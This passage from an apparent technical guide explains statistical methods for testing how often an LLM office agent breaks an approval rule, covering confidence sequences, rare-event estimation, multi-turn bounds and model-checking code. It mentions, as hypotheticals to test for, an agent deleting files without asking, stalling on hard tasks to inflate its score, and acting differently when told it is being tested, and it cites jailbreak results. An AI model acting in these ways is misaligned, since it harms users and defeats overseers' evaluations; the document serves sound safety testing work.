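The sequential test ends in a pass or a fail, which is enough to decide on one release. It does not measure how often the office agent deletes without asking. The observed rate when the test stops is a poor estimate, because tests tend to stop after a lucky or unlucky streak, which pushes the rate towards an extreme. In the earlier simulation, an agent with a true compliance rate of 95% passed at run 69 with one violation, for an observed rate of 98.6%. A developer needs an estimate of the rate, with an interval around it, to compare two versions, forecast the damage from a month of use, or choose a threshold.

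### Three intervals for the same 300 runs

Suppose that 9 of 300 independent runs violate ¬*irr* W *ask*, so the observed rate is 97%.

The exact Clopper–Pearson interval contains every violation rate that fits this result reasonably well. At 95% confidence, its upper end is 5.6%, the rate at which nine or fewer violations would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is 1.4%, the rate at which nine or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Between about 140 and 560 of the next 10,000 runs should therefore contain a violation, give or take some random variation.

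Hoeffding's inequality, which the model-checking literature often credits to Okamoto, gives a sample size instead. The observed rate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05, the formula requires 738 runs for a margin of ±0.05 and 18,445 for ±0.01. Because it must hold for any true rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most, it requires more runs than necessary for an agent that nearly always complies. Nimal (2010), in *Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking*, compared it with ordinary confidence intervals on one of PRISM's example models, and the intervals reached ±0.01 with fewer than 9,200 runs. For an agent that complies 95% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,825 runs for ±0.01. However, the formula lets the tester fix the number of runs without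 guessing the rate.

Both methods assume that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who recalculates a 95% interval as results arrive, and stops when it looks good, has a much higher chance of error. For normally distributed data, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance that at least one interval misses the true value from 5% to about 19%, and with unlimited checks a miss is eventually certain.

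A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. A simple version keeps every violation rate u for which

Pr(exactly v violations in n runs, if the rate is u) > 0.05 / (n + 1).

This again follows from Ville's inequality, which justified the strict limits of the sequential test. If every rate from 0 to 1 were equally likely, each possible number of violations would have probability 1/(n + 1). Dividing this by the probability of the observed number at the true rate gives a ratio that, by the inequality, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The rule excludes the true rate only if the ratio reaches 20, so the chance that it ever does so is also at most 5%.

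| Method | 95% interval for the rate of compliant runs | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 94.4% to 98.6% | After a number of runs fixed in advance |
| Hoeffding | 89.2% to 100% | After a number of runs fixed in advance |
| Confidence sequence | 91.9% to 99.3% | After any number of runs, with any number of looks |

At 300 runs the confidence sequence is about three-quarters wider than the exact interval, but the tester can apply it to the runs of a sequential test that has already stopped. For the simulated agent that passed at run 69, it gives an interval from 87.0% to almost 100%, which includes the true rate of 95%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses confidence sequences to compare several versions of a service, and stops the comparison once the best version's interval no longer overlaps the others.

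A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the violation rate before any runs, and updates it with the results. The prior is usually a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which become a + v and b + n − v after v violations in n runs. With a = b = 1, every rate is equally likely at first, and the 300 runs give an average of 3.3% and a 95% interval from 1.6% to 5.6%. A tester who has seen an earlier version do well might choose a = 2 and b = 198, which lowers the average to 2.2%. This prior is sensible only if the new version resembles the old one. The prior matters most when violations are few, as they are under a strict requirement.

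### What a strict threshold costs

The cheapest evidence for a high rate is a series of runs without a violation. If the true rate is p, all n runs comply with probability pⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least p, the tester therefore needs pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p).

Since −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, this is about 3 divided by the largest acceptable violation rate. The table assumes each run costs $2 and takes five minutes.

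| Required rate | Runs, all without a violation | Cost | Time, one run at a time | Time, 20 runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | $118 | 4.9 hours | 15 minutes |
| 0.99 | 299 | $598 | 25 hours | 75 minutes |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | $5,990 | 10.4 days | 12.5 hours |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | $59,912 | 104 days | 5.2 days |

The bound is one-sided, so it needs fewer clean runs than the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. In a Bayesian analysis, the number of runs also depends on the prior. A prior with a = b = 1 requires 58 clean runs instead of 59 to be 95% sure of the first requirement, and a prior with a = 1 and b = 19 requires only 40.

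An agent that violates the rule at a tenth of the allowed rate still has about a one in four chance of failing this test, because a single violation in the planned runs is enough to fail. The tester can decide in advance to allow one violation, which raises the number of runs needed for a compliance rate of 0.95 from 59 to 93. At strict thresholds, people also have to check the runs that an LLM judge flags, because a judge that wrongly flags 0.3% of clean runs would flag about nine of 2,995 clean runs.

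Reports of zero violations often leave out an upper bound on the violation rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) notes that "zero is not a rate" and cites a test of o4-mini that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to about 1 in 930.

Measuring the rate of a rare violation costs even more than bounding it. An estimate with a relative standard error of 10% needs about 100 violations. If one run in 10,000 has a violation, observing that many takes about a million runs and costs $2 million. Yet a service that handles 10,000 requests a day would see such a violation about once a day.

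### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by testing a different agent that breaks the rule more often, then correcting for the difference. For the office agent, it works as follows:

1. The tester makes a modified copy of the model that is more likely to delete without asking.
2. The modified agent does the runs, and the software records the probability that each model gives to every token (a word or part of a word) that the agent writes.
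3. Each run with a violation gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Compliant runs count as zero.
4. The average over all runs is the estimate for the original agent.

Suppose the two agents differ only at one decision, where the original agent deletes without asking with probability 0.001 and the modified agent with probability 0.5. In 1,000 runs, the modified agent commits about 500 violations, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need about a million runs to be as precise.

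Real agents write thousands of tokens, and a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the ratio typically varies by 5% from token to token, and the variations are independent, a one-standard-deviation difference changes the weight by a factor of 2 for a 200-token run and more than 9 for a 2,000-token run. A few runs then dominate the average.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, limit this problem by keeping the modified model close to the original. They create the modified model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations. They can also mix the two models' probabilities, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens so that every later ratio is one. On harmful requests to five small open models, their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer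 samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Their results also show that a single sample can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most probable token, but to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one rewording raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk when users phrase the same request differently.

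The modified model can also miss some of the ways to fail. The office agent might delete a folder with the delete tool or with a script. If the modified agent uses the delete tool more often but rarely writes scripts, most samples will contain no deletions by script, and the estimate will usually be too low. When one does appear, its weight may be enormous. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and points out that it can occur even when the weights in a sample look stable.

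Yang and colleagues retrain the modified model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For one family of events rarer than 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

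Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, then push its token probabilities in the direction opposite to that training until failures are common enough to count. From the failures in one batch, they calculate how quickly the failure rate changes along this path and extrapolate back to the trained model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, plus a scan that needed little compute and no labels, they estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The tasks were short pieces of code, not conversations.

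All three methods need a model's weights or its full token probabilities, so a customer of a closed model generally can't use them. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with a simulated user, but they did not test it. In this formula, only the agent's tokens contribute to the weight, because both agents face the same simulator and the probabilities of the user's messages cancel out.

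### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the model unchanged and saves promising runs partway through. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the office agent deletes without asking only after the software has compressed a long conversation and dropped the approval rule from the text. The tester can then divide the path to a violation into three stages:

1. Start 200 runs from the beginning. In 20 of them, the conversation grows long enough for the software to compress it. Save the complete state of each at that moment.
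2. Start 200 new runs from randomly chosen copies of those 20 states. In 10 of them, the compressed text omits the approval rule. Save these states.
3. Start 200 more runs from copies of those 10. In 40 of them, the agent deletes without asking.

The estimate is (20/200) × (10/200) × (40/200) = 0.001. If the saved states at each stage are about equally risky, its relative standard error is about 40%. Plain sampling would need about 6,200 complete runs for the same precision, and 600 complete runs would produce fewer than one violation on average.

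The tester must be able to save a run partway through, including the simulated user's state, and resume it with fresh randomness, but doesn't need token probabilities.

Researchers in statistical model checking call this version Fixed Effort because it uses a fixed number of runs at each stage. According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the choice of stages. In the example, the stages must cover every route to a violation. If the agent sometimes deletes without asking at the first turn, before any compression, the estimate omits those runs unless the tester counts them separately.

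A stage can also group states that have very different chances of leading to a violation. Suppose that only one compressed conversation in 50 can ever lead to one. Two-thirds of the time, the 20 saved states will include no such conversation, and the final estimate will be zero however many copies the tester runs. To choose good stages, the tester needs some idea of which conversations are moving toward a violation. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that attempts to get a chatbot past its safety rules have no natural score for measuring this progress.

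Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start with many partial outputs of equal weight. At regular checkpoints, their method sorts the outputs into groups, copies outputs in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. It finally adds up the weights of the outputs in which the event occurred. Outputs can reach the event by any route, and the average over many repeats equals the true probability regardless of the grouping. The paper also measured how much worse the method performs when the groups are badly chosen.

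A single estimate can still be far off. In one test, a small story-writing model continued a prompt that led to a toxic story with probability 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. When outputs were assigned to groups at random, 91.2% of the estimates were zero. For the average to be correct, the rest must average about 11 times the true probability. Grouping outputs first by the model's internal representations and later by a toxicity score reduced the share of zeros to 2.9%, but this version was still only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

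Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to the internal activations of models with one, two and four layers to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The best method depended on how they scored errors. Their method often did best when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety test.

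A tester can avoid saving runs by preparing a starting state by hand for each stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2024 test of this kind, in which two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of a task's four milestones. From those 40 failures per model, the original researchers calculated a 97.5% Bayesian upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the whole task. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper bound of about 9% at the same level. The milestone-based bound is lower because it multiplies four success rates with independent priors.

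Multiplying the stage probabilities this way can be badly wrong. Suppose the office agent skips approval only when an old note tells it to, and one run in ten has such a note. If the tester randomly decides whether to include the note each time they prepare a state, two successive stages each succeed in 10% of tests, and their product is 1%. In a real run, the note is present for both stages or for neither, so the true rate is 10%. States saved from real runs avoid this error because they still contain the note.

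*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier rare-event methods for language models because they offer no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. Plain sampling is therefore safer for a release decision with a stated error rate, even at the prices in the table. Rare-event methods are better for finding ways an agent can fail and choosing which failures to test on a larger scale.

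### Multiplying over turns

The earlier figure of 36% for 20 steps at 95% each assumed that the steps were independent. If 95% is the worst case over all possible histories, 36% is a lower bound on the chance of a run without a violation. Such a bound is usually weak because it applies the worst turn's compliance rate to every turn. Suppose a 20-turn conversation has one risky turn, with a compliance rate of 0.90, and 19 turns at 0.999. The probability of no violation is 0.90 × 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 88%, but the worst-case bound is 0.90²⁰ ≈ 12%.

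An average rate per turn doesn't even give a lower bound, because an agent's steps are not independent (*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, 2026).

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tighter lower bound on the probability that a chatbot stays safe for k turns. Liu, Chong and colleagues divide conversations into groups with similar embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) and use one worst-case safety rate for turns that stay within a group and another for turns that move between groups. In their example, these rates are 0.98 and 0.70, and a 20-turn conversation moves between groups three times. The bound is then 0.98¹⁷ × 0.70³ ≈ 24%, compared with 12% from a single worst-case rate of 0.90.

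The improvement depends on a limit on how often the conversation moves, and a hostile user has no reason to stay within that limit. The numbers in the comparison are also inconsistent if they are all true worst cases, because a chatbot that is safe in only 70% of moves can't have an overall worst case of 90%.

Their second assumption, safety persistence, requires that each turn, with probability at least β, is safe and keeps most of the conversation's distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of βᵏ. They present this as an improvement when β is higher than the worst-case chance of a safe turn, but the exact β can't be higher than that chance, because every turn that meets both conditions is safe.

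The resulting bounds are far too low for a 95% requirement. For GPT-4o, an older model, the bound was 55% over 5 turns and 32% over 10. Under Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually from harmless requests, the model stayed safe in 78% of trials over 5 turns and 62% over 10. The formal bound doesn't apply to Crescendo because it covers only small changes to the characters of a message. Each observed rate comes from 100 trials, so the margin of error is roughly ±10 percentage points in most cases, not the ±5 the paper reports.

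The office agent's tester can avoid this problem by sampling whole conversations of the required length.

### Why a rate at 10 turns does not extend to 100

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, describes how risk changes during a conversation. The hazard at a turn is the chance of a first violation at that turn, among runs that have had none so far. If hₜ is the hazard at turn t, the probability of reaching turn k without a violation is exactly

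(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ).

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, September 2026) measured the hazard at each step, meaning the probability that an agent gives in at that step if it hasn't already, in 84,540 runs with eight models. The task copied the marshmallow test from psychology. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow, which ended the run, or keep waiting for two. On average, 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step and 17.6% did so by the end. The average hazard over the other 19 steps was only about 0.7%. If it had stayed at the first-step level, about 72% of agents would have given in by the end.

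GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave in mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run. Telling the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by 8.65. The hazard therefore need not be constant, but these figures don't predict the office agent's behaviour, because the task has only two actions, the models are old, and giving in is a poor choice rather than a breach of permission.

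Three invented versions of the office agent show what this means for the approval rule. All of them comply in 97% of 10-turn runs.

| Hazard | Compliant over 10 turns | Compliant over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 3% at the first turn, then zero | 97% | 97% |
| The same at every turn | 97% | 74% |
| The same until turn 60, then 5% per turn after the software compresses the conversation | 97% | 11% |

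The second and third agents behave identically for the first 60 turns, so a tester could not tell them apart even with a million 10-turn runs. The tester has to run some conversations to 100 turns. A 100-turn conversation costs more than ten times as much as a 10-turn one if the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If all turns are equally long, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 turns' worth of text instead of 55, about 92 times as much, although providers often charge less for text they have already processed.

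Runs that hit a turn limit still provide evidence about the turns before it. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Bogdanov and colleagues use, estimates the hazard at each turn from the runs that are still going. If 200 runs reach turn 30 and two of them have their first violation there, that turn contributes a factor of 198/200 to the estimated probability of no violation. A run that ends without a violation because the agent finished the task has satisfied the approval rule, so it counts as a pass for a claim about whole runs. If the tester treats it as cut off instead, the result estimates what would happen if every conversation continued, and it will be wrong if the easy tasks finish first.

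## Formulas that independent runs cannot settle

The tests and intervals described so far need a verdict of holds or fails from each run, and runs drawn from a fixed population. For some requirements on the office agent, at least one of these is missing. A run may stop before the formula is decided, the formula may itself contain a probability, the user's behaviour may have no probability distribution, or the claim may compare two conditions when each run belongs to only one.

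### "Eventually" and the turn limit

The formula F *report* (the agent reports back at some point) has no deadline. Suppose a tester stops every run after 30 turns. The agent reports in 264 of 300 runs, the conversation ends without a report in 6, and the turn limit cuts off the other 30 before any report. Whether the agent passes a 95% requirement depends on how the tester counts those 30 runs.

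| Cut-off runs count as | Observed rate | 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) | Meets 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 264/300 = 88.0% | 83.8% to 91.5% | No |
| Successes | 294/300 = 98.0% | 95.7% to 99.3% | Yes |
| Nothing (left out) | 264/270 = 97.8% | 95.2% to 99.2% | Yes |

Leaving out the unfinished runs changes the population to conversations that finish within 30 turns. The agent influences which conversations finish in time, so it could raise its score by stalling on difficult tasks.

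A safer method uses the first two rows together. The true rate lies between the two ways of counting, so the range from 83.8% to 99.3% covers it with at least 95% confidence. In a sequential test, the tester can keep two sums, one for each way of counting. The agent passes only if it passes when cut-off runs count as violations, and fails only if it fails when they count as successes. Longer runs can close a gap of ten percentage points, but more runs of the same length will not. If the tester resumes the 30 cut-off runs until turn 60, and the agent reports in 24 of them and ends 2 without a report, the observed rate is between 96.0% and 97.3%. PRISM reports an error, instead of choosing a way to count, if any path is still undecided at its length limit, 10,000 steps by default.

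On a finite Markov chain, software can decide such runs without waiting forever. Every run eventually enters a group of states that it cannot leave, and then keeps revisiting every state in the group. If the group contains no goal state, a run that has not already reached the goal never will. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2017), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, detect these groups from the run itself. Suppose every transition in the chain has a probability of at least p_min, and a run has taken k transitions from each state in a group without leaving the group. If the group has an exit, the chance that the run has missed it is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. With p_min = 0.01 and k = 500, that is about 0.7%.

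A run may pass through several groups that look closed, so the method requires more visits for each new one. The allowed errors for successive groups are δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, adding up to δ. Misjudged runs can shift the observed rate by at most δ, so the tester narrows the indifference region by δ on each side. On one benchmark with about 1.7 quadrillion states, the test took 31 seconds, while PRISM's exact method timed out after 15 minutes.

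The method does not work on the office agent. The agent's state is its whole history, so no state occurs twice and k never exceeds one. The agent also has no useful p_min. If each token in a 50-token message has probability 0.5, the message has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. With a p_min that small, 99% confidence would require about 5 × 10¹⁵ visits to each state.

A tester could group similar histories into one state, such as "checking whether the payment has arrived", but then the guarantee no longer holds. An agent that has checked 40 times may give up and report instead of checking again, or the software may compress the conversation and break the loop.

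Daca and colleagues note that a tester can check bounded formulas by watching runs, without knowing anything else about the chain. The natural substitute here is P≥0.95[F≤30 *report*], with each turn as one step. The 30 cut-off runs then count as violations of F≤30 *report*. This formula is stricter than the original, so a pass also establishes that the agent eventually reports in at least 95% of runs. A fail leaves open whether the missing reports would have come later. For the approval rule ¬*irr* W *ask*, the bounded version is more lenient. An agent that violates the rule too often within 30 turns also violates it too often without the cap, but a pass does not rule out violations after turn 30.

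### A probability inside the formula

Consider again the nested requirement

P≥0.95[G(*pending* → P≥0.8[F≤2 *ask*])],

which allows at most 5% of runs to reach a pending deletion where the agent is too unlikely to ask in time. Testing it takes repeated continuations from each pending deletion. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) treats an inner claim of this kind as an atomic proposition whose label comes from a separate statistical test.

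With 200 outer runs, five pending deletions in each and 200 continuations from each deletion, the tester needs 200 × 5 × 200 = 200,000 continuations to produce the labels. The continuations cost $40,000 at 20 cents each, while the outer runs cost $400 at $2 each. A third level of probability, with the same numbers, would multiply the number of continuations by another 1,000. *Statistical Model Checking: An Overview* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes this growth as exponential.

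Errors in the inner tests also affect the outer verdict. Let a be the chance that they make a good run look bad, and b the chance that they make a bad run look good. A theorem by Younes, which Legay and Delahaye report, adjusts the two levels of the outer test:

- the acceptable level p₀ becomes p₀(1 − a)
- the unacceptable level p₁ becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − b).

With p₀ = 0.95, p₁ = 0.90 and a = b = 1%, the adjusted acceptable and unacceptable levels are 0.9405 and 0.901. A sequential test of an agent at the acceptable level then takes about 263 outer runs on average, up from 159. With a = b = 5%, the levels become 0.9025 and 0.905. The acceptable level is now below the unacceptable one, so no number of outer runs can separate them.

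A run with five pending deletions has five chances of a false alarm, so keeping a, the chance that a good run looks bad, at 1% requires a false fail rate of about 0.2% in each inner test. 200 continuations are too few for that. If the inner test has to separate an 85% chance of asking from a 75% chance, both of its error rates are about 4% with 200 continuations, and a good run looks bad 17% of the time. A fixed-size test needs about 414 continuations to reduce the false fail rate to 0.2% and the false pass rate to 1%. For the same error rates, a sequential test needs about 154 on average where the agent asks 85% of the time, and about 49 where it asks 95% of the time. If the true chance at a deletion is between 75% and 85%, either verdict is acceptable, so the outer rate has no definite value when many deletions are in that range.

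Legay and Delahaye add that the known methods for nested formulas work only on systems with the Markov property, which sampling does not need when formulas are not nested. For the office agent, this means that each saved state must contain everything that affects what happens next. Younes's tool *Ymer* tests nested formulas on simulated models, where a program can copy the state exactly. The office agent's state includes its conversation and saved notes, the files, the mailbox, the bank account, the clock and the simulated user's memory, and the software has to restore all of these before each continuation. A payment or email that reaches the outside world cannot be undone, so the tools have to be replicas that the tester can reset.

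Ordinary runs can sometimes settle the matter more cheaply. Let w be the probability that a run reaches a weak point, meaning a pending deletion where the agent has less than an 80% chance of asking in time. From the first weak point, the agent fails to ask in time in more than 20% of continuations. The share of runs with a late or missing request is therefore more than 0.2w. If that share is at most 1%, w must be below 5%. An agent that satisfies

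P≥0.99[G(*pending* → F≤2 *ask*)]

thus also satisfies the nested requirement, and 299 runs without a violation are enough to show this with 95% confidence. The implication works in only one direction: the earlier agent with three pending deletions and a 0.9 chance of asking in time at each satisfies the nested requirement but fails the simpler one. A fail on the simpler formula also does not show whether the lapses cluster at a few weak points.

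### Users without fixed probabilities

A developer may want the approval rule to hold for every user, including one who is trying to break it. A user strategy is a rule that picks the user's next message from the conversation so far. The requirement is then a claim about a maximum:

max over all user strategies of Pr(¬*ask* U (*irr* ∧ ¬*ask*)) ≤ 0.05.

Sampling needs a probability distribution over the user's choices, and the requirement does not provide one. When a model leaves such choices open, PRISM's simulator picks each option with equal probability and displays a warning. This can hide violations that depend on a particular sequence of choices. Suppose the user can either wait or tell the agent to hurry at each of six points. The agent deletes without asking in 60% of runs where the user says "hurry" all six times, and never otherwise. With random choices, the violation rate is 0.60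 / 2⁶ ≈ 0.9%, so the agent easily passes, although a user who always says "hurry" would see a violation in most runs.

In *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) sample whole strategies instead of single choices. A number identifies each strategy. At every choice, the software applies a hash function (which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number) to the strategy's number and the history so far, and uses the result to pick an option. A strategy always makes the same choice after the same history, so the tester can run it many times without storing a table of its choices.

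Testing many strategies also creates more chances for error. Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 runs to estimate one rate within ±0.05 at 95% confidence. Estimating rates for 100 strategies at once requires 1,654 runs each, or 165,400 in total. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues reduce the total by giving every candidate a few runs, dropping the less promising half and using the next round of runs on the rest. By their formula, this can reduce the number of runs by a factor of more than 60 when a single estimate needs 738.

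The confidence covers only the sampled strategies. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) explains why this limit is fundamental. Finding a strategy with a 60% violation rate shows that the maximum is at least about 60%, but the sample may always have missed a worse one. Ruling that out would require knowing how likely the sampling is to find the worst strategy, and calculating that probability is about as hard as solving the original problem.

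In the example with six choices, 100 random strategies that depend only on the turn have a 79% chance of including the one that always says "hurry". If the violation took 20 repetitions instead of six, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

The office agent adds a difficulty because it words its messages differently in each run, and a hash function gives an unrelated result if even one character of its input changes. If the hash covers the full conversation, one "strategy" therefore behaves like a user who chooses at random, and all strategies have about the same violation rate. The tester can instead hash a short summary, such as the turn number and whether the agent has asked yet. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues mention such partially informed strategies. These strategies respond only to what the summary contains, so they miss a user who exploits a particular phrase. The tester also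 has to supply the list of possible replies, and a user can write things not on it.

People or another language model can also write hostile strategies directly, and this often finds one with a high violation rate sooner. The tester should then measure the strategy with the highest observed rate again on fresh runs, because that rate may be high by chance. If 100 strategies all have a true violation rate of 5% and each gets 20 runs, there is an 80% chance that at least one shows a rate of 20% or more.

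Computing a maximum over every strategy requires an explicit model. Parker argues that exhaustive analysis can be preferable to simulation when chance and free choices interact. He cites a study that used exhaustive analysis to find weaknesses in an energy-management protocol when some participants behaved selfishly.

The closest claim a tester can settle by sampling alone is that the agent meets the 95% requirement with each user on a published list, such as 20 scripted users. This guarantees nothing about other users. An average over the list is weaker still because it can hide one bad case, as an average over tasks can.

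### Comparing two rates

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the agent asks first equally often whether or not the prompt says that it is being tested. Let a be the rate of compliant runs with that statement and b the rate without it. Runs cannot establish that a and b are exactly equal, because a difference of 0.01 percentage points would take millions of runs to detect. The tester must therefore choose a tolerance, such as 0.05, and test whether |a − b| ≤ 0.05.

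*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* extends the SPRT to such claims. The two rates form a point in a square, with a on one axis and b on the other. The claim holds in a band along the diagonal. Around each edge of the band, the tester marks off a strip in which either verdict is acceptable, for example where the rates differ by between 4 and 6 points. These strips are the two-dimensional version of the indifference region. The test then works as follows:

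1. Do one run in each condition and update the two observed rates.
2. If the observed point is in an indifference strip, continue sampling.
3. If it is inside the inner band (a gap of at most 4 points), find the point with a gap of at least 6 points that makes the results most probable. Call it q.
4. Find the point r in the inner band that is hardest to distinguish from q.
5. Compare the probability of the results under r and under q. Accept the claim if the ratio passes Wald's limit, and otherwise continue.

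If the observed gap is above 6 points, the same steps apply with the roles reversed, and the test can reject the claim. The method requires the region where the claim holds to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The band is convex, but the claim that the rates differ by *more* than 5 points holds in two separate corners, so the tester has to test each one and add the error rates.

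With both error rates at 5%, testing an agent that complies 95% of the time in both conditions takes roughly 330 pairs of runs. If the agent complies 97% of the time in one condition and 93% in the other, at the edge of the inner band, the test takes about 1,500 pairs. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) proposes a Bayesian alternative to the SPRT for such claims.

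In four case studies from computer security, the extended SPRT gave the right answer in at least 98 of 100 repeats, with target error rates of 1%. One case study was of a protocol with 1,000 participants and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. Narrowing the indifference region tenfold required about ten times as many samples. For a program with 20 threads, the average rose from 770 to 7,600. Those samples took about a millisecond each, whereas 7,600 runs of the office agent would cost $15,200.

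The proof that the error rates hold is less convincing than the experiments. It derives a bound on probabilities from a comparison of averages, and Wald's argument does not cover an algorithm that keeps choosing new points q and r as results arrive. A cautious tester could check the error rates by simulation, or could instead compute a 97.5% confidence sequence for each condition and accept the claim once every rate in one interval is within 5 points of every rate in the other. The second method is usually slower, but its guarantee holds however often the tester checks the results.

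When both rates are high, two ordinary tests can replace the comparison, because a and b cannot differ by more than 5 points if each is at least 0.95. The tester runs a separate SPRT in each condition, with 0.95 as the unacceptable level. An agent that complies 80% of the time in both conditions fails these tests, although it behaves consistently. An agent that complies 99.9% of the time when told about the test and 95.1% otherwise should usually pass if the acceptable level is close to 0.95, although it breaks the rule 49 times as often when it isn't told. The full comparison with a 5-point tolerance also allows this gap, so for rare violations the tester should limit the ratio of the two violation rates instead of their difference.

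Equal rates would not show that the agent behaves the same way in real use, because it may suspect a test in both conditions.

The comparison also depends on the user. A requirement that the two rates agree for *every* user strategy combines both problems, and *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) proves that no algorithm can decide all such claims, even given a complete Markov decision process. The problem becomes decidable if strategies use neither randomness nor memory, but a real user remembers what the agent has said. The tester therefore has to fix one user simulator and use it in both conditions.

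## Software that tests agents by sampling, and what it has shown

Once the office agent's tester has chosen a formula, a population and two error rates, they need software to run the agent repeatedly and count the runs that satisfy the formula. Programs called statistical model checkers already do this kind of testing for simulated systems such as communication protocols, and connecting one to a language-model agent takes little code.

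### Connecting the office agent

IMT Lucca's *MultiVeStA* presents a statistical model checker that attaches to existing discrete event simulators, programs that simulate a system as a series of events. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, explain that it needs only three operations from the simulator: *reset* starts a new run with a given random seed, *next* advances the run by one step, and *eval* returns the current value of a requested quantity. For the office agent, the connecting code could look like this:

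```
reset(seed):
    restore the saved files, accounts and notes
    use the seed to draw a task and a user
    monitor = "no request yet"
    finished = false

next():
    if not finished:
        let the agent, a tool or the simulated user act once
        label the new event with ask and irr
        update the monitor
        finished = the conversation has ended,
                   or the monitor's verdict is final

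eval("compliant"):
    return 0 if the monitor is in "violated", otherwise 1
```

MultiVeStA estimates the average value that *eval* returns. Here that average is the share of runs that satisfy ¬*irr* W *ask*, so the model checker does not have to interpret the formula. If the tester requests the value after 200 steps, the result covers only violations within those steps.

Ending a run as soon as the verdict is final saves money. Run A from the first section would stop at step 3 of 6, when the agent asks. Checking a second formula about later events, such as the agent reporting back, would require the rest of the run.

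*reset* is the easiest operation to get wrong. In an earlier link between MultiVeStA and Mesa, a Python library for simulating populations, programmers might have to find and clear data left over from earlier runs by hand. The current link builds a new model for every run. The seed controls less of a run with the office agent than with an ordinary simulator. It fixes the task and the user, but a hosted language model may answer differently the next time, so the tester should save every trace because a violation may not recur.

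The sequential test itself adds only a few lines. With levels of 0.95 and 0.90, error rates of 5% and the strict limits, it is:

```
S = 0
for n = 1 to the cap:
    reset(n), then call next() until finished or 200 steps have passed
    if eval("compliant") = 1: S = S - 0.054
    otherwise:                S = S + 0.693
    if S <= -2.996: report "pass" and stop
    if S >=  2.996: report "fail" and stop
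report "inconclusive"
```

### How the model checkers differ

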